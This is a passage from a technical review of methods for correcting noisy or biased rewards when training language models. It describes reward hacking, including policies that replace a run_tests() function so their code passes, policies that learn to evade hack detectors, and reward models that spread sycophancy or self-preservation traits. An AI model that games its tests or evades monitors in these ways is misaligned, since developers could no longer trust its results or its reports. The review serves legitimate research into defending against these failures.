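Sampled IPO beat DIPO in four of the seven rows, although DIPO has the stronger theory. Qwen3-1.7B, which was the weak judge for DDPO, also produced the "human" labels in the summary and dialogue tests and graded the results.

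The experiments lack the most important comparison, a policy trained on the human labels alone. When annotators are evenly split between two answers, a human label has a variance of 0.25, while the difference between a human label and one reversed 40% of the time has a variance of 0.40. The human labels alone would then estimate the average preference more precisely than the corrected AI labels. Consistent with this, DIPO+ beat DIPO in every row. The experiments show that subtracting the error is better than mixing the labels, but they don't show that the AI labels were useful.

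### Correcting a pass/fail reward

For a pass/fail reward, developers need only two numbers: the rate a at which wrong answers pass and the rate b at which right answers fail. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each reward with

corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a pass becomes 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.2/0.7 ≈ −0.29. The averages are then correct:

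- A wrong answer passes 20% of the time, so it earns 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0.
- A right answer passes 90% of the time, so it earns 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1.

Standard GRPO would cancel this correction. It samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The subtraction removes the shift by a, and the division removes the factor 1/(1 − a − b). El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either skip the division, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does, or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation of the true rewards.

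They tested standard GRPO with these error rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-0.6B reached 75.7% accuracy without correction, 75.4% with the corrected reward alone, and 77.9% with both the corrected reward and the adjusted division. It reached 78.4% with exact rewards, so the full method recovered 81% of the gap between uncorrected and exact rewards. The first two runs should in theory have identical updates, so the 0.3-point difference between them is probably random variation.

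In nine Dr. GRPO tests with artificial noise, the correction recovered 21% to 55% of the gap for Qwen models. Even when the average reward is correct, noise in individual rewards still slows learning.

With real reward models, the researchers first had to estimate a and b. They set aside about 1,494 GSM8K problems and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to make wrong ones. These artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to detect than the policy's own. The accuracies with Dr. GRPO were:

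| Policy | Reward model | a | b | Uncorrected | Corrected | Exact rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 72.6% | 74.9% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 70.9% | 73.2% | 74.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 0.216 | 0.324 | 64.0% | 68.5% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AceMath-7B | 0.020 | 0.392 | 52.5% | 59.2% | 65.7% |

For AceMath, the recovery fractions are 67% and 51%. For the other reward model, the corrected policies beat those trained on exact rewards, so training on exact rewards doesn't give an upper bound on performance. On programming problems, the gain was at most 1.5 points.

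Some of the correction's benefit may come from the training settings. With constant error rates, the average observed reward is a + (1 − a − b) · true reward. At a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the noise has the same average effect as dividing β by 0.7, and the correction undoes this. Developers might get much of the same benefit by relaxing the KL penalty, without estimating any error rates. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, similarly describe a related correction as effectively a change in learning rate. El Mansouri and colleagues had also switched off ratio clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers* that the uncorrected baseline improved by about 6 points in a short test with clipping restored.

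The correction also requires a + b to be less than 1. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues find that the rewards carry no information about which answers are right when a + b is exactly 1, and that training favours wrong answers when it is above 1.

### Errors that the policy can seek out

Noise-corrected GRPO treats every wrong answer as equally likely to pass. Under a systematic bias, some wrong answers nearly always pass, and the policy can learn to produce them. The corrected reward can't prevent this because a pass always earns more than a fail. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a wrong answer that always passes earns 1.14, while a right answer earns 1 on average. The correction increases the gap between them from 0.10 to 0.14.

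Egashira and colleagues built such errors into an exact checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker also accepted near misses, the false-pass rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy learned to write code with made-up results. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with the exact checker. Training could collapse even when the false-pass rate started very low, so a careful audit of the base policy would have given little warning. Systematic false fails mostly delayed learning, because the policy could learn to avoid them.

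None of the 58 studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed tested noise-corrected GRPO, or the method most similar to it, against false passes that a policy can exploit. That similar method comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). One version of it needs only the false-fail rate, but it failed on wrong labels that matched the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

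An estimate of the average bias also goes out of date when training changes the mix of answers. In the audit example, suppose the judge passes 95% of answers with uncheckable citations and experts pass 35%, compared with 78% and 68% for the other answers. Training then raises the share of answers with uncheckable citations from 10% to 50%. The judge's pass rate rises to 87%, and developers who subtract the old estimate of 15 points would see an improvement from 65% to 72%, although the experts' pass rate had fallen to 52%. Subtracting 60 points for answers with uncheckable citations and 10 for the others would still give the correct pass rate, as long as the bias within each group stayed the same.

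DIPO updates its estimate at every step by reweighting the same human labels towards the current policy's outputs, but this requires some of the labelled outputs to be similar to those outputs. In the earlier example of a hundred rare bad answers, 200 labels on base-policy samples would include only about two bad answers. At β = 8, each would need a weight of 97, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on those two labels. DIPO limits these weights, which makes the estimate more stable but leaves some of the bias uncorrected.

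Cai and colleagues keep their estimate current by collecting new labels during training. A small language model rechecks about a tenth of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This tracks the false-fail rate, but nobody rechecks the answers that passed, so a rising false-pass rate would go unnoticed.

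## Correcting the reward while the policy trains

Developers check a corrected reward on one policy's outputs, but training then changes the policy, and nobody has checked the new outputs. A correction can therefore stop working partway through training, just as an estimate of the average bias goes out of date. Developers can collect trusted information as the policy changes and update the reward each time.

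The example of the hundred rare bad answers shows why this helps. Suppose trusted labels have corrected ninety of them. The base policy gives the other ten so rarely that developers would have to label an average of about 29,000 answers to see them all. After training at β = 8, about 39 labels are enough, but only because the policy has learned to give one of those ten bad answers 75% of the time.

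### Repairing the policy or starting again

Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of iterated RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, they used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to compare two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then fitted a much smaller reward model to these comparisons.

In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the base policy passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances with every method of combining data from different rounds. Keeping every comparison worked better than using only the newest ones or a mixed sample of the same size. Part of that advantage must come from having more data, because the full set was four times as large by then.

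The best results came from restarting each round from the base policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Long training had made the policy's outputs so uniform that further training had little variety to select from. Starting partway between the old and new policies gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Every design still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

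### Written feedback from an expert

An over-optimised policy is hard to repair, so it helps to catch the decline early. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) pause training when an expert's scores begin to fall, collect new critiques from the expert and use them to update the proxy. A strong language model stands in for the expert, and the proxy is a copy of the policy used as a grader.

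| | Short stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and proxy | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Expert | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Task | Write a 1,000-word story on a given topic | Plan the first experiment for an AI alignment project |
| Training prompts | 500 | About 300 |
| Gain from training on the expert's own scores | 39 points | 18 points |

For each output it sees, the expert writes a detailed critique and then gives a score from 0 to 100. One way to pass this on to the proxy is to rewrite its grading instructions. For the stories, the procedure was as follows:

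1. The expert grades new stories from the current policy.
2. The expert model compares ten of these critiques with the proxy's own and writes a rubric that would bring the proxy closer to the expert. It does this 20 times.
3. The researchers keep the three rubrics that agree best with the expert's scores on 800 other stories.
4. They train the policy for 50 steps on the average score from these rubrics.
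5. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average score has fallen by more than one standard deviation, the procedure returns to step 1. Otherwise it continues from step 4.

Each rubric needs only ten critiques, so most of the expert's work goes into choosing between rubrics and watching for a decline.

The other way is to fine-tune the proxy until it reproduces the expert's whole critique and score. Ye and Benton do this first on outputs from the base policy and then, at fixed intervals, on outputs from the latest policy. This takes thousands of examples, because fine-tuning on a small number made the proxy agree with the expert less than before.

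They also tested whether it matters which critiques go in the grading prompt. They compared choosing at random with choosing the outputs on which the proxy's repeated grades varied most, and with choosing those on which the proxy and the expert disagreed most. Neither alternative improved the proxy's agreement with the expert. Two prompts written from the same critiques differed more than the selection methods did, so writing and testing several prompts was more useful than choosing examples carefully. The comparison used only prompts with five to ten critiques, chosen from about a hundred outputs, and is only weak evidence about which examples to use for fine-tuning.

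### Measuring agreement with the expert

The training algorithm compares outputs for the same prompt, so Ye and Benton also measure agreement between the proxy and the expert within each prompt. An output's *advantage* is its score minus the average score for that prompt. They calculate the correlation between the proxy's advantages and the expert's for each prompt, then average the correlations across prompts.

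Suppose the expert gives four stories 40, 50, 60 and 70 points, and the proxy gives them 60, 70, 80 and 70. The proxy's scores are 15 points too high on average, which has no effect on training. The expert's advantages are −15, −5, 5 and 15, and the proxy's are −10, 0, 10 and 0. The correlation between the two sets of advantages is 0.63.

A small training step changes each output's probability in proportion to its current probability and its proxy advantage. This gives

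change in the expert's average score ≈ step size × average of (expert score × proxy advantage)

The right-hand side is positive when the two sets of advantages are positively correlated. In that case, training on the proxy should also improve the expert's score, at least for one small step.

In practice this estimate was too optimistic, nearly always predicting improvement even while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that problems such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can make the score collapse suddenly. An average over current outputs also gives little weight to rare outputs that training is about to make common, which is why training on the earlier proxy could still produce mostly bad answers despite its correlation of 0.83.

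The correlation is more useful for comparing proxies of the same type. Rubrics with better initial agreement usually led to better policies. But measuring that agreement reliably took around a thousand expert grades, far more than writing a rubric did.

### How quickly agreement decays

How long a correction lasted depended on how the proxy had learned from the expert. With rubrics, the first update helped but later ones added almost nothing. After 350 training steps, new rubrics based on fresh critiques generally agreed with the expert less than the first rubrics had at the start.

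Ye and Benton also trained a scalar reward model, which predicts the expert's score directly, without using the critique. It had as much data as the largest fine-tuning run, with 20,000 expert grades at the start and 10,000 more at each update. Every update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against it again within 200 steps. The policy took much longer to over-optimise against the proxy trained on full critiques. With updates 800 steps apart, training on that proxy performed as well as training on the expert's own scores.

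The critiques may have helped because they explain why a story is good, or because the proxy trained on them writes its own critique before scoring a story, which the scalar model does not do. The researchers also trained the proxy on critiques it had written after seeing the expert's comments without the score. It did as well as a proxy trained on the same number of full critiques with scores, so the expert's scores seem to add little. This test does not separate the two explanations, because the proxy both learned from the expert's reasons and reasoned before grading.

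A retraining test gives the clearest evidence about where labels should come from. The researchers trained a new policy from scratch against each of the proxies from successive rounds. Near the base policy, all the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well, but after several hundred steps the later ones agreed more. The policy trained on the first proxy, which had learned only from base-policy outputs, fell short of the ceiling, while those trained on the second and third proxies reached it. A check on ordinary outputs at the start of training would not have revealed this difference.

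### How much performance the feedback recovered

Ye and Benton report the share of the gap that each method closes between the untrained policy and a policy trained on the expert's scores. The recovery fraction instead starts from the policy trained on the uncorrected proxy. That policy already closed 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans. If f is this share and p is the share that a corrected policy closes, then

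recovery = (p − f) / (1 − f)

| Task and method | Expert labels compared with the ceiling | Gap closed from the untrained policy | Recovery fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, rubrics | 50 times fewer | 35% | 29% |
| Stories, fine-tuning with few labels | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% | 78% |
| Stories, fine-tuning with many labels | 3 times fewer | 100% | 100% |
| Plans, rubrics | 30 times fewer | About 35% | −7% |
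| Plans, fine-tuning | 10 times fewer | 100% | 100% |

For the research plans, rubrics were no better than the uncorrected proxy. The negative figure amounts to less than one point on the expert's scale and is probably noise. Haiku 4.5 was already a fairly good grader, so there was less for written guidance to improve.

The rubric run for stories used about 3,000 expert grades, which implies that the ceiling used about 150,000. The smallest fine-tuning run started with 3,000 grades and added 1,500 at each update, and the largest started with 20,000 and added 10,000. Three updates would bring the totals to 7,500 and 50,000, which match the ratios in the table.

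These fractions are conservative in one respect, because the uncorrected proxy's score comes from its best checkpoint, which the researchers found by asking the expert. Without the expert's help, developers might train for too long and end with a worse policy, and the correction would then appear to recover more.

The fractions may be too high in other respects. The expert that supplied the feedback also graded the final policies, so a policy could have scored higher by learning quirks in that expert's scoring. Long training on the expert's scores made the outputs repetitive, so the researchers decided by hand where to stop, and the ceiling depends on that decision. They ran each method only once or twice. Their strongest result is that a fine-tuned proxy can stand in for a particular expert model. They did not test how well the method works with human experts.

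### Penalties written during training

Developers can also leave the reward model unchanged and penalise its exploits as they appear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Dynalize method, which gets its trusted information from a second language model, GLM 5.2, instead of from new human labels.

Every five training steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers together with their reward scores. It looks for faults in the answers that the reward model prefers, since training already discourages the others. If it finds a fault that no existing penalty covers, it can add one new penalty, with a short description. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the policy trains on

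reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

Baldo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B for 200 steps on two tasks. One task was to write a counsellor's next reply to a patient, which was scored by a reward model trained on psychologists' preferences. The other was to write short stories. They tested the policies on separate benchmarks for each task, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories. "Late average" means the average over steps 150 to 200.

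| Task | Reward model only, best | Reward model only, late average | With penalties, best | With penalties, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Stories | 58.9 | 56.0 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Without penalties, the policies kept gaining reward while their benchmark scores fell. The share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the policies' reasoning, which the reward model does not score. By the end, 59% of the reasoning traces for stories named the online forum that the prompts came from, up from 1%.

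Much of the gain in counselling is in style. The penalties improved the score for natural, unformulaic communication by 1.14 points but the score for clinical accuracy by only 0.19. GLM 5.2 also graded the benchmark, so it might have rewarded policies for avoiding the faults that it had itself named. Two other judges rated the same conversations and found gaps of 0.46 and 0.64 points in the late average, at least as large as GLM 5.2's 0.45. Each figure comes from a single training run per method, and the recovery fraction can't be calculated because there is no policy trained on a gold reward.

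The method can act only on exploits that have already appeared. Even with other penalties in place, the habit of starting answers with "Okay" grew as it did without any, until a penalty targeted it. A penalty can also be too small to remove the incentive. If the reward model adds more than 0.5 points for a habit, a single penalty of 0.5 still leaves a net gain.

### Retraining the reward model on known exploits

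Once developers have a list of exploits, they can train the reward model not to reward them. Baldo and colleagues tried this with the counselling reward model. From the answers generated during training, they picked those that triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model. They paired each with a penalised answer to the same prompt. They added the resulting 15,000 or so pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

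The new model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, almost the same as the old model's 78.48%. When the researchers trained a policy on it, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize found 15 penalties during this run, and Baldo and colleagues describe them as mostly different from the 20 it had found with the old model.

The two lists overlap more than this suggests. Both include a penalty called "Stacked multi-part questions", and by our reading at least six of the 15 describe nearly the same fault as an earlier one, such as repeating the patient's words before asking a question. The retraining therefore failed to remove some of the old exploits, even though a third of the data targeted them, and it also failed to prevent new ones. One new fault was replying with a single abrupt word, the opposite of the padding that many of the original penalties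 targeted, so the correction may have introduced its own bias.

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find new ways to exploit a corrected reward model. Their experiment is too limited to show that retraining cannot work, because it ran only one round and used no new expert labels. The preferred answers also had to score well with the old reward model, so the new pairs repeated that model's other preferences along with the correction. But in Ye and Benton's retraining test, a proxy updated on an expert's critiques of the trained policy's outputs held up for a whole new run. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the two results together suggest that new labels need to come from a better source than the reward model.

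### Penalising exploits or discarding them

When a detector catches an exploit, developers can either penalise the answer or leave it out of the update. In late 2025, Aria Wong compared the two on LeetCode programming problems. The environment graded each solution by calling a function named run_tests(), but a solution could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name.

The policy, Qwen3-4B, tried the loophole in only 0.09% of its answers before training. In every run without an intervention, it learned to exploit the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, 79% of its answers passed only the tests it had written itself, and another 14% were correct but still replaced the tests. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* studies both a loophole of this kind and medical conversations in which flattering the user earns part of the reward. *Designing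 Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third task, writing biographies.

Wong trained each combination of detector and intervention three times. With an exact detector, penalties kept the hacking rate at about 0% and discarding kept it at 0.9%. Both policies solved more problems than one trained without the loophole. The hacking rates differ slightly because a penalised hack scores below the group's average whenever another answer in the group is correct, which makes it less likely, while a discarded hack has no effect. Discarding also kept correct answers that replaced the tests, and these became more common during training.

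With less accurate detectors the results varied from run to run:

- **An exact detector with 10% of its verdicts reversed.** With penalties, one of the three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%.
- **A probe, which reads the policy's internal activations.** It was only about 80% accurate during training. No run learned to hack with penalties, but one did with discarding.
- **Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.** Its accuracy during training was about 50%, though it still caught 85% to 95% of the hacks. Penalties gave some protection, while two of the three runs with discarding learned to hack.

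Across all five detectors, including one with 30% of its verdicts reversed, hacking exceeded 20% in four of 15 runs with discarding and one of 15 with penalties. A difference this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. But penalties also punished honest answers that the detector flagged by mistake. At the same detector accuracy, policies trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties.

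The policy may also learn to avoid detection. In runs where the policy learned to hack, detector accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. In one of these runs, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much worse at grading long answers. The detector then rejected nearly everything, so the few hacks it missed dominated each update.

### How large the penalty must be

The failed run with penalties shows why a fixed penalty can be too small. In Wong's experiment, a correctly formatted answer earned 0.5 points and passing the tests earned 3 more. The penalty was also 3, so a hack earned 0.5 if the detector caught it and 3.5 if not. At a detection rate of 90%, hacking earned 0.8 on average, more than the 0.5 that most honest failures earned. If the detector catches a share c of hacks, the penalty must exceed 3/c for hacking to earn less on average than an honest failure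 with correct formatting, which is about 3.3 points at 90% detection and 4.3 at 70%.

Even a perfect detector may not be enough to stop hacking if a penalised hack gets the same reward as an honest failure. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this on LeetCode problems by having a reliable checker review every answer that a weaker one had passed. When the reliable checker's reward replaced the weaker one's, between 1.4% and 21.1% of answers were still hacks late in training, depending on the run. Wong's exact detector also gave hacks the same reward as failures, but almost no hacks remained, so results with this reward seem to vary widely between experiments as well as between runs.

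The remaining hacks probably persist because correct answers that include their own tests still earn the full reward. Training therefore doesn't discourage the habit of including tests, and on harder problems the same habit produces hacks. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports that the share of hacks under this reward rose from 0.2% on the easiest third of its held-out problems to 4.5% on the hardest third.

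A larger penalty removed the problem. The researchers used

reward = 2 × reliable checker's reward − weak checker's reward

If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, a hack now earns −1 instead of 0. This penalty eliminated hacks in all three runs and reduced attempts to hack to at most 0.12% of answers. *HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a similar effect in code generation. With a small penalty, cheating still earned more than failing when no honest solution could pass a problem's visible tests. Cheating made up about 1% of answers when the penalty was larger.

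These results suggest that replacing a wrong score with the true one is not always enough. If the true reward measures only whether the code works, a hack and an honest failure get the same score, so even a perfect correction gives the policy no reason to prefer failing honestly. Developers who think that tampering with the tests is worse than failing have to make the reward for tampering lower.

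### What repeated correction costs

One-off and repeated corrections need very different amounts of expert work. The table includes envelope sampling as an example of one-off correction.

| Method | New trusted labels | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope sampling on clinical notes | 8 graded notes | One earlier training run on the uncorrected judge |
| Iterated RLHF, Wolf and colleagues | 4,000 comparisons over four rounds | Three more rounds of reward-model and policy training |
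| Rubrics for stories, Ye and Benton | About 3,000 critiques | Six gradings of every output |
| Fine-tuned proxy for stories, Ye and Benton | About 7,500 to 50,000 critiques | Fine-tuning at every update |
| Evolving penalties, Baldo and colleagues | None | About 100,000 checks by a judge and 40 reviews by GLM 5.2 |

If an expert took ten minutes to write each critique, the rubrics for stories would take 500 hours, the smallest fine-tuning run 1,250 hours, and grading every output for the ceiling 25,000 hours. The eight clinical notes would take less than an hour and a half, but that correction only kept the policy from getting worse, whereas the critiques taught a policy to write much better stories. The small number of labels in the clinical experiment therefore doesn't show that one-off correction is more efficient.

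Automatic checks don't take up the expert's time, but they add to the computing bill. Manifund's *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, a page on a research-funding website, puts the total cost of Wong's experiments at $7,909, including $884 for the Claude judge. Six training runs used the judge, so it cost at most about $147 per run. Wong says a run with the probe cost about $60, so having an inexpensive language model check every answer may cost more than the training itself.

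Developers can save on later runs by reusing a corrected proxy, if it remains reliable when they train a new policy on it. The later proxies in the story experiment remained reliable for a new policy of the same kind on the same task. A larger policy, or one that trains for longer, could still produce outputs that none of the expert's critiques covered.

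## Why misbehaviour can persist after correction

Developers usually judge a correction by whether the new reward agrees with their trusted labels, but a reward can pass this check and still train a policy that misbehaves. The labels show which answers are better, but not why they are better, how the model arrived at them, or which behaviour training will reinforce once the known bias is gone.

### When one bias replaces another

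Reward models often overrate long answers, and a common correction is to subtract a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested what this does to a policy. They trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with GRPO on

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three settings, λ = 0, 4 and 8. As the penalty rose, the averages changed as follows:

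| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the policy expresses | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the change in both. The penalty didn't change accuracy on a multiple-choice test, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the correction a success.

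Lamparth and colleagues call this *reward bias substitution*. They attribute it to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models already tending to score confident answers higher. At λ = 8, a 25-token caveat reduces the policy's reward by 2 points.

The experiment supports only part of this explanation. Accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by 4, so the policy became overconfident mainly by getting more answers wrong. Shorter answers may leave less room to work out a fact. The researchers chose the size of the penalty instead of fitting it to the reward model's length bias, so some of the harm may come from penalising length too heavily.

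Knowing that two traits are linked isn't enough to predict how training will affect them. In 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault, replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others. Sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment, even though this link suggested that a length penalty might increase it.

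*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) studies settings where some hacks are detectable and others are not. When the researchers penalised answers with detectable hacks, the policies converged on a high rate of undetectable ones. Baldo and colleagues also found that a counselling reward model retrained on known exploits ended up with some new ones.

### Why tests on fixed answers miss the change

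Most tests of a corrected reward model use a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can show whether a correction will help or harm the trained policy, even if the test includes every answer's true reward, because the outcome also depends on the base policy.

Suppose a proxy overrates both padded answers and short bluffs, and developers correct only the first error:

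| Answer | True reward | Proxy | Corrected proxy | Base policy A | Base policy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 80% | 80% |
| Short and careful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 18% | 2% |
| Short bluff | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2% | 18% |

The correction gives padded answers exactly the right score. At β = 3, it raises policy A's average true reward from 0.50 to 0.71 but lowers policy B's from 0.50 to 0.29. Before the correction, both policies gave almost only padded answers. Afterwards, about half of their answers are short, and policy B's short answers are mostly bluffs. A test on fixed answers could show that the proxy still overrates bluffs, but it would give the same result for both policies.

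The researchers also prove that one can distinguish success from substitution by measuring only true reward and the other unwanted traits on the outputs of policies trained before and after the correction. This is true almost by definition, because they define both outcomes by those measurements. Their definition is also strict, since it counts any change in another unwanted trait as a redirection, even if the trait becomes less common.

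Lamparth and colleagues found this problem when they re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length, using five reward models to pick the best of several answers. Across all answers to a set of general instructions, the adjustment cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four strongest reward models now preferred shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original correlation. On school mathematics problems, all five still favoured longer answers, and four did so more strongly than before.

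The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the fall was found in the researchers' own re-examination. Another twelve reported that true reward rose for a trained or selected policy but didn't track enough other traits to rule out substitution. The remaining thirteen didn't measure how correction affected a policy's true reward.

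### Editing named biases out of a reward model

Two methods from 2026 remove biases by editing the last step of a reward model. The earlier steps turn the prompt and answer into a list of numbers h, and the last step computes the score as a weighted sum w · h. Changing the weights w changes what the model rewards without retraining the rest of the network.

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, start from pairs that contain a good answer and a version with one deliberate fault, such as a fake authority or a missing caveat. They keep the pairs on which the reward model prefers the faulty version. For each type of fault, the average difference in h between the two versions gives a direction, and the method subtracts the part of w that lies along these directions:

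new w = w − α · (part of w along the fault directions)

Across eight reward models, this raised accuracy on the targeted faults by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 7.4 for the better of two fine-tuning baselines. The paper reports that accuracy on the other faults also improved for all eight models, but its results show improvements for five and small declines for three. In one model, accuracy on a harder benchmark rose from 32% to 64% for chat and fell from 36% to 29% for mathematics.

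All these results come from scoring fixed answers. The researchers acknowledge that they did not study what happens when a policy trains on the edited reward.

The values chosen for α make this gap important. At α = 1 the edit removes the part of w that rewards the faults, and above 1 it reverses that part. The chosen values ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so the edit reversed that part in every model. At 2.5 the reversed part is one and a half times as large as the original. The reversal helps on fixed pairs, because the faulty version is always the worse one. But training a policy on such a reward could push it into the opposite fault, such as adding unnecessary caveats.

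In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained policies. Their method learns a separate edit for each of several named traits, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. It learns to recognise each trait from natural differences between answers and from rewrites that change only that trait. For a new dataset, it ranks the traits by how strongly the scores depend on them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the highest-ranked edits, without labels showing which answers are better.

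On fixed answers, combining several edits raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on three benchmarks. The researchers then trained two policies with GRPO on one of these reward models, before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the results, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Policy | Training reward | Quality | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
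|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (untrained) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (untrained) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

These results are the better evidence against bias substitution. Answers became shorter and less sycophantic, with no loss of quality. But the main policy results don't include expressed confidence or factual accuracy, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty. The test also used a favourable reward model, because editing had improved it more than any other model on two of the three benchmarks.

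### Right labels, wrong lesson

A comparison between two answers shows which one is better but not what makes it better. If a policy's good answers share an unwanted trait, correct labels will also favour that trait.

Suppose a policy's good answers all praise a certain brand and its poor answers never do. Annotators prefer the good answers, and the fitted reward model scores them 2 points higher. The labels fit equally well whether the model gives both points for quality, both for the praise, or one for each. In the last case, an answer with the praise scores 1 point higher than an otherwise identical answer without it, and training at β = 3 multiplies the odds of the praise by 20.

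In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a policy of this kind by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B. When a prompt contained "can you", the policy gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that didn't. Alignment tampering doesn't require intent, despite its name. The policy only has to produce the answers that annotators compare.

GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. Only the preferred answer mentioned AI in 41.2% of pairs, and only the rejected one did in 0.1%. Human labellers using the same method produced similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%. But when two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 preferred the one that didn't 79.4% of the time, so the labellers were not favouring the word itself.

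The reward model fitted to these labels learned the opposite preference, scoring the answer with the keyword higher in 76.9% of such matched pairs. The policy's overall rate of mentioning AI rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and DPO. Its answers also won more comparisons against the original policy's answers, so a developer tracking only quality would have seen steady progress.

The trigger words were not essential. The researchers trained another policy to link quality and keyword on all prompts, and let its reward model choose the best of N answers:

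| Answers to choose from | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answers that mention AI | 45.4% | 65.0% | 81.6% | 93.6% | 97.2% |

The reward model came close to the maximum rates of 70% with two answers and 91% with four, which it would have reached by picking an answer with the keyword whenever one was available. Best-of-N selection also amplified nine more serious traits, including sexism, brand promotion and a drive for self-preservation. When quality and the keyword were only weakly linked, the rate still rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, but it did not rise when the link was negligible.

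Selecting answers with a reward model that doesn't favour a trait can still amplify that trait. Hahm and colleagues tried four independent reward models, all of which scored the answer without the keyword higher in matched pairs. Selecting answers with these models still amplified the keyword, because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained it. Even an exact score for quality would have had this effect.

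The researchers also ran the reverse test. They fitted reward models to the biased comparisons and used them to train two ordinary policies, in which quality was not linked to the keyword. The rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one policy and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These increases are much smaller, though the policies were different models and the figures come from the checkpoints with the best win rates. A biased reward can therefore spread the trait by itself, but the effect was strongest when the policy also lacked good answers without the trait.

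All of this evidence comes from policies that the researchers trained to have the problem, so it does not show whether ordinary training produces such links often enough to matter.

### What the attempted fixes cost

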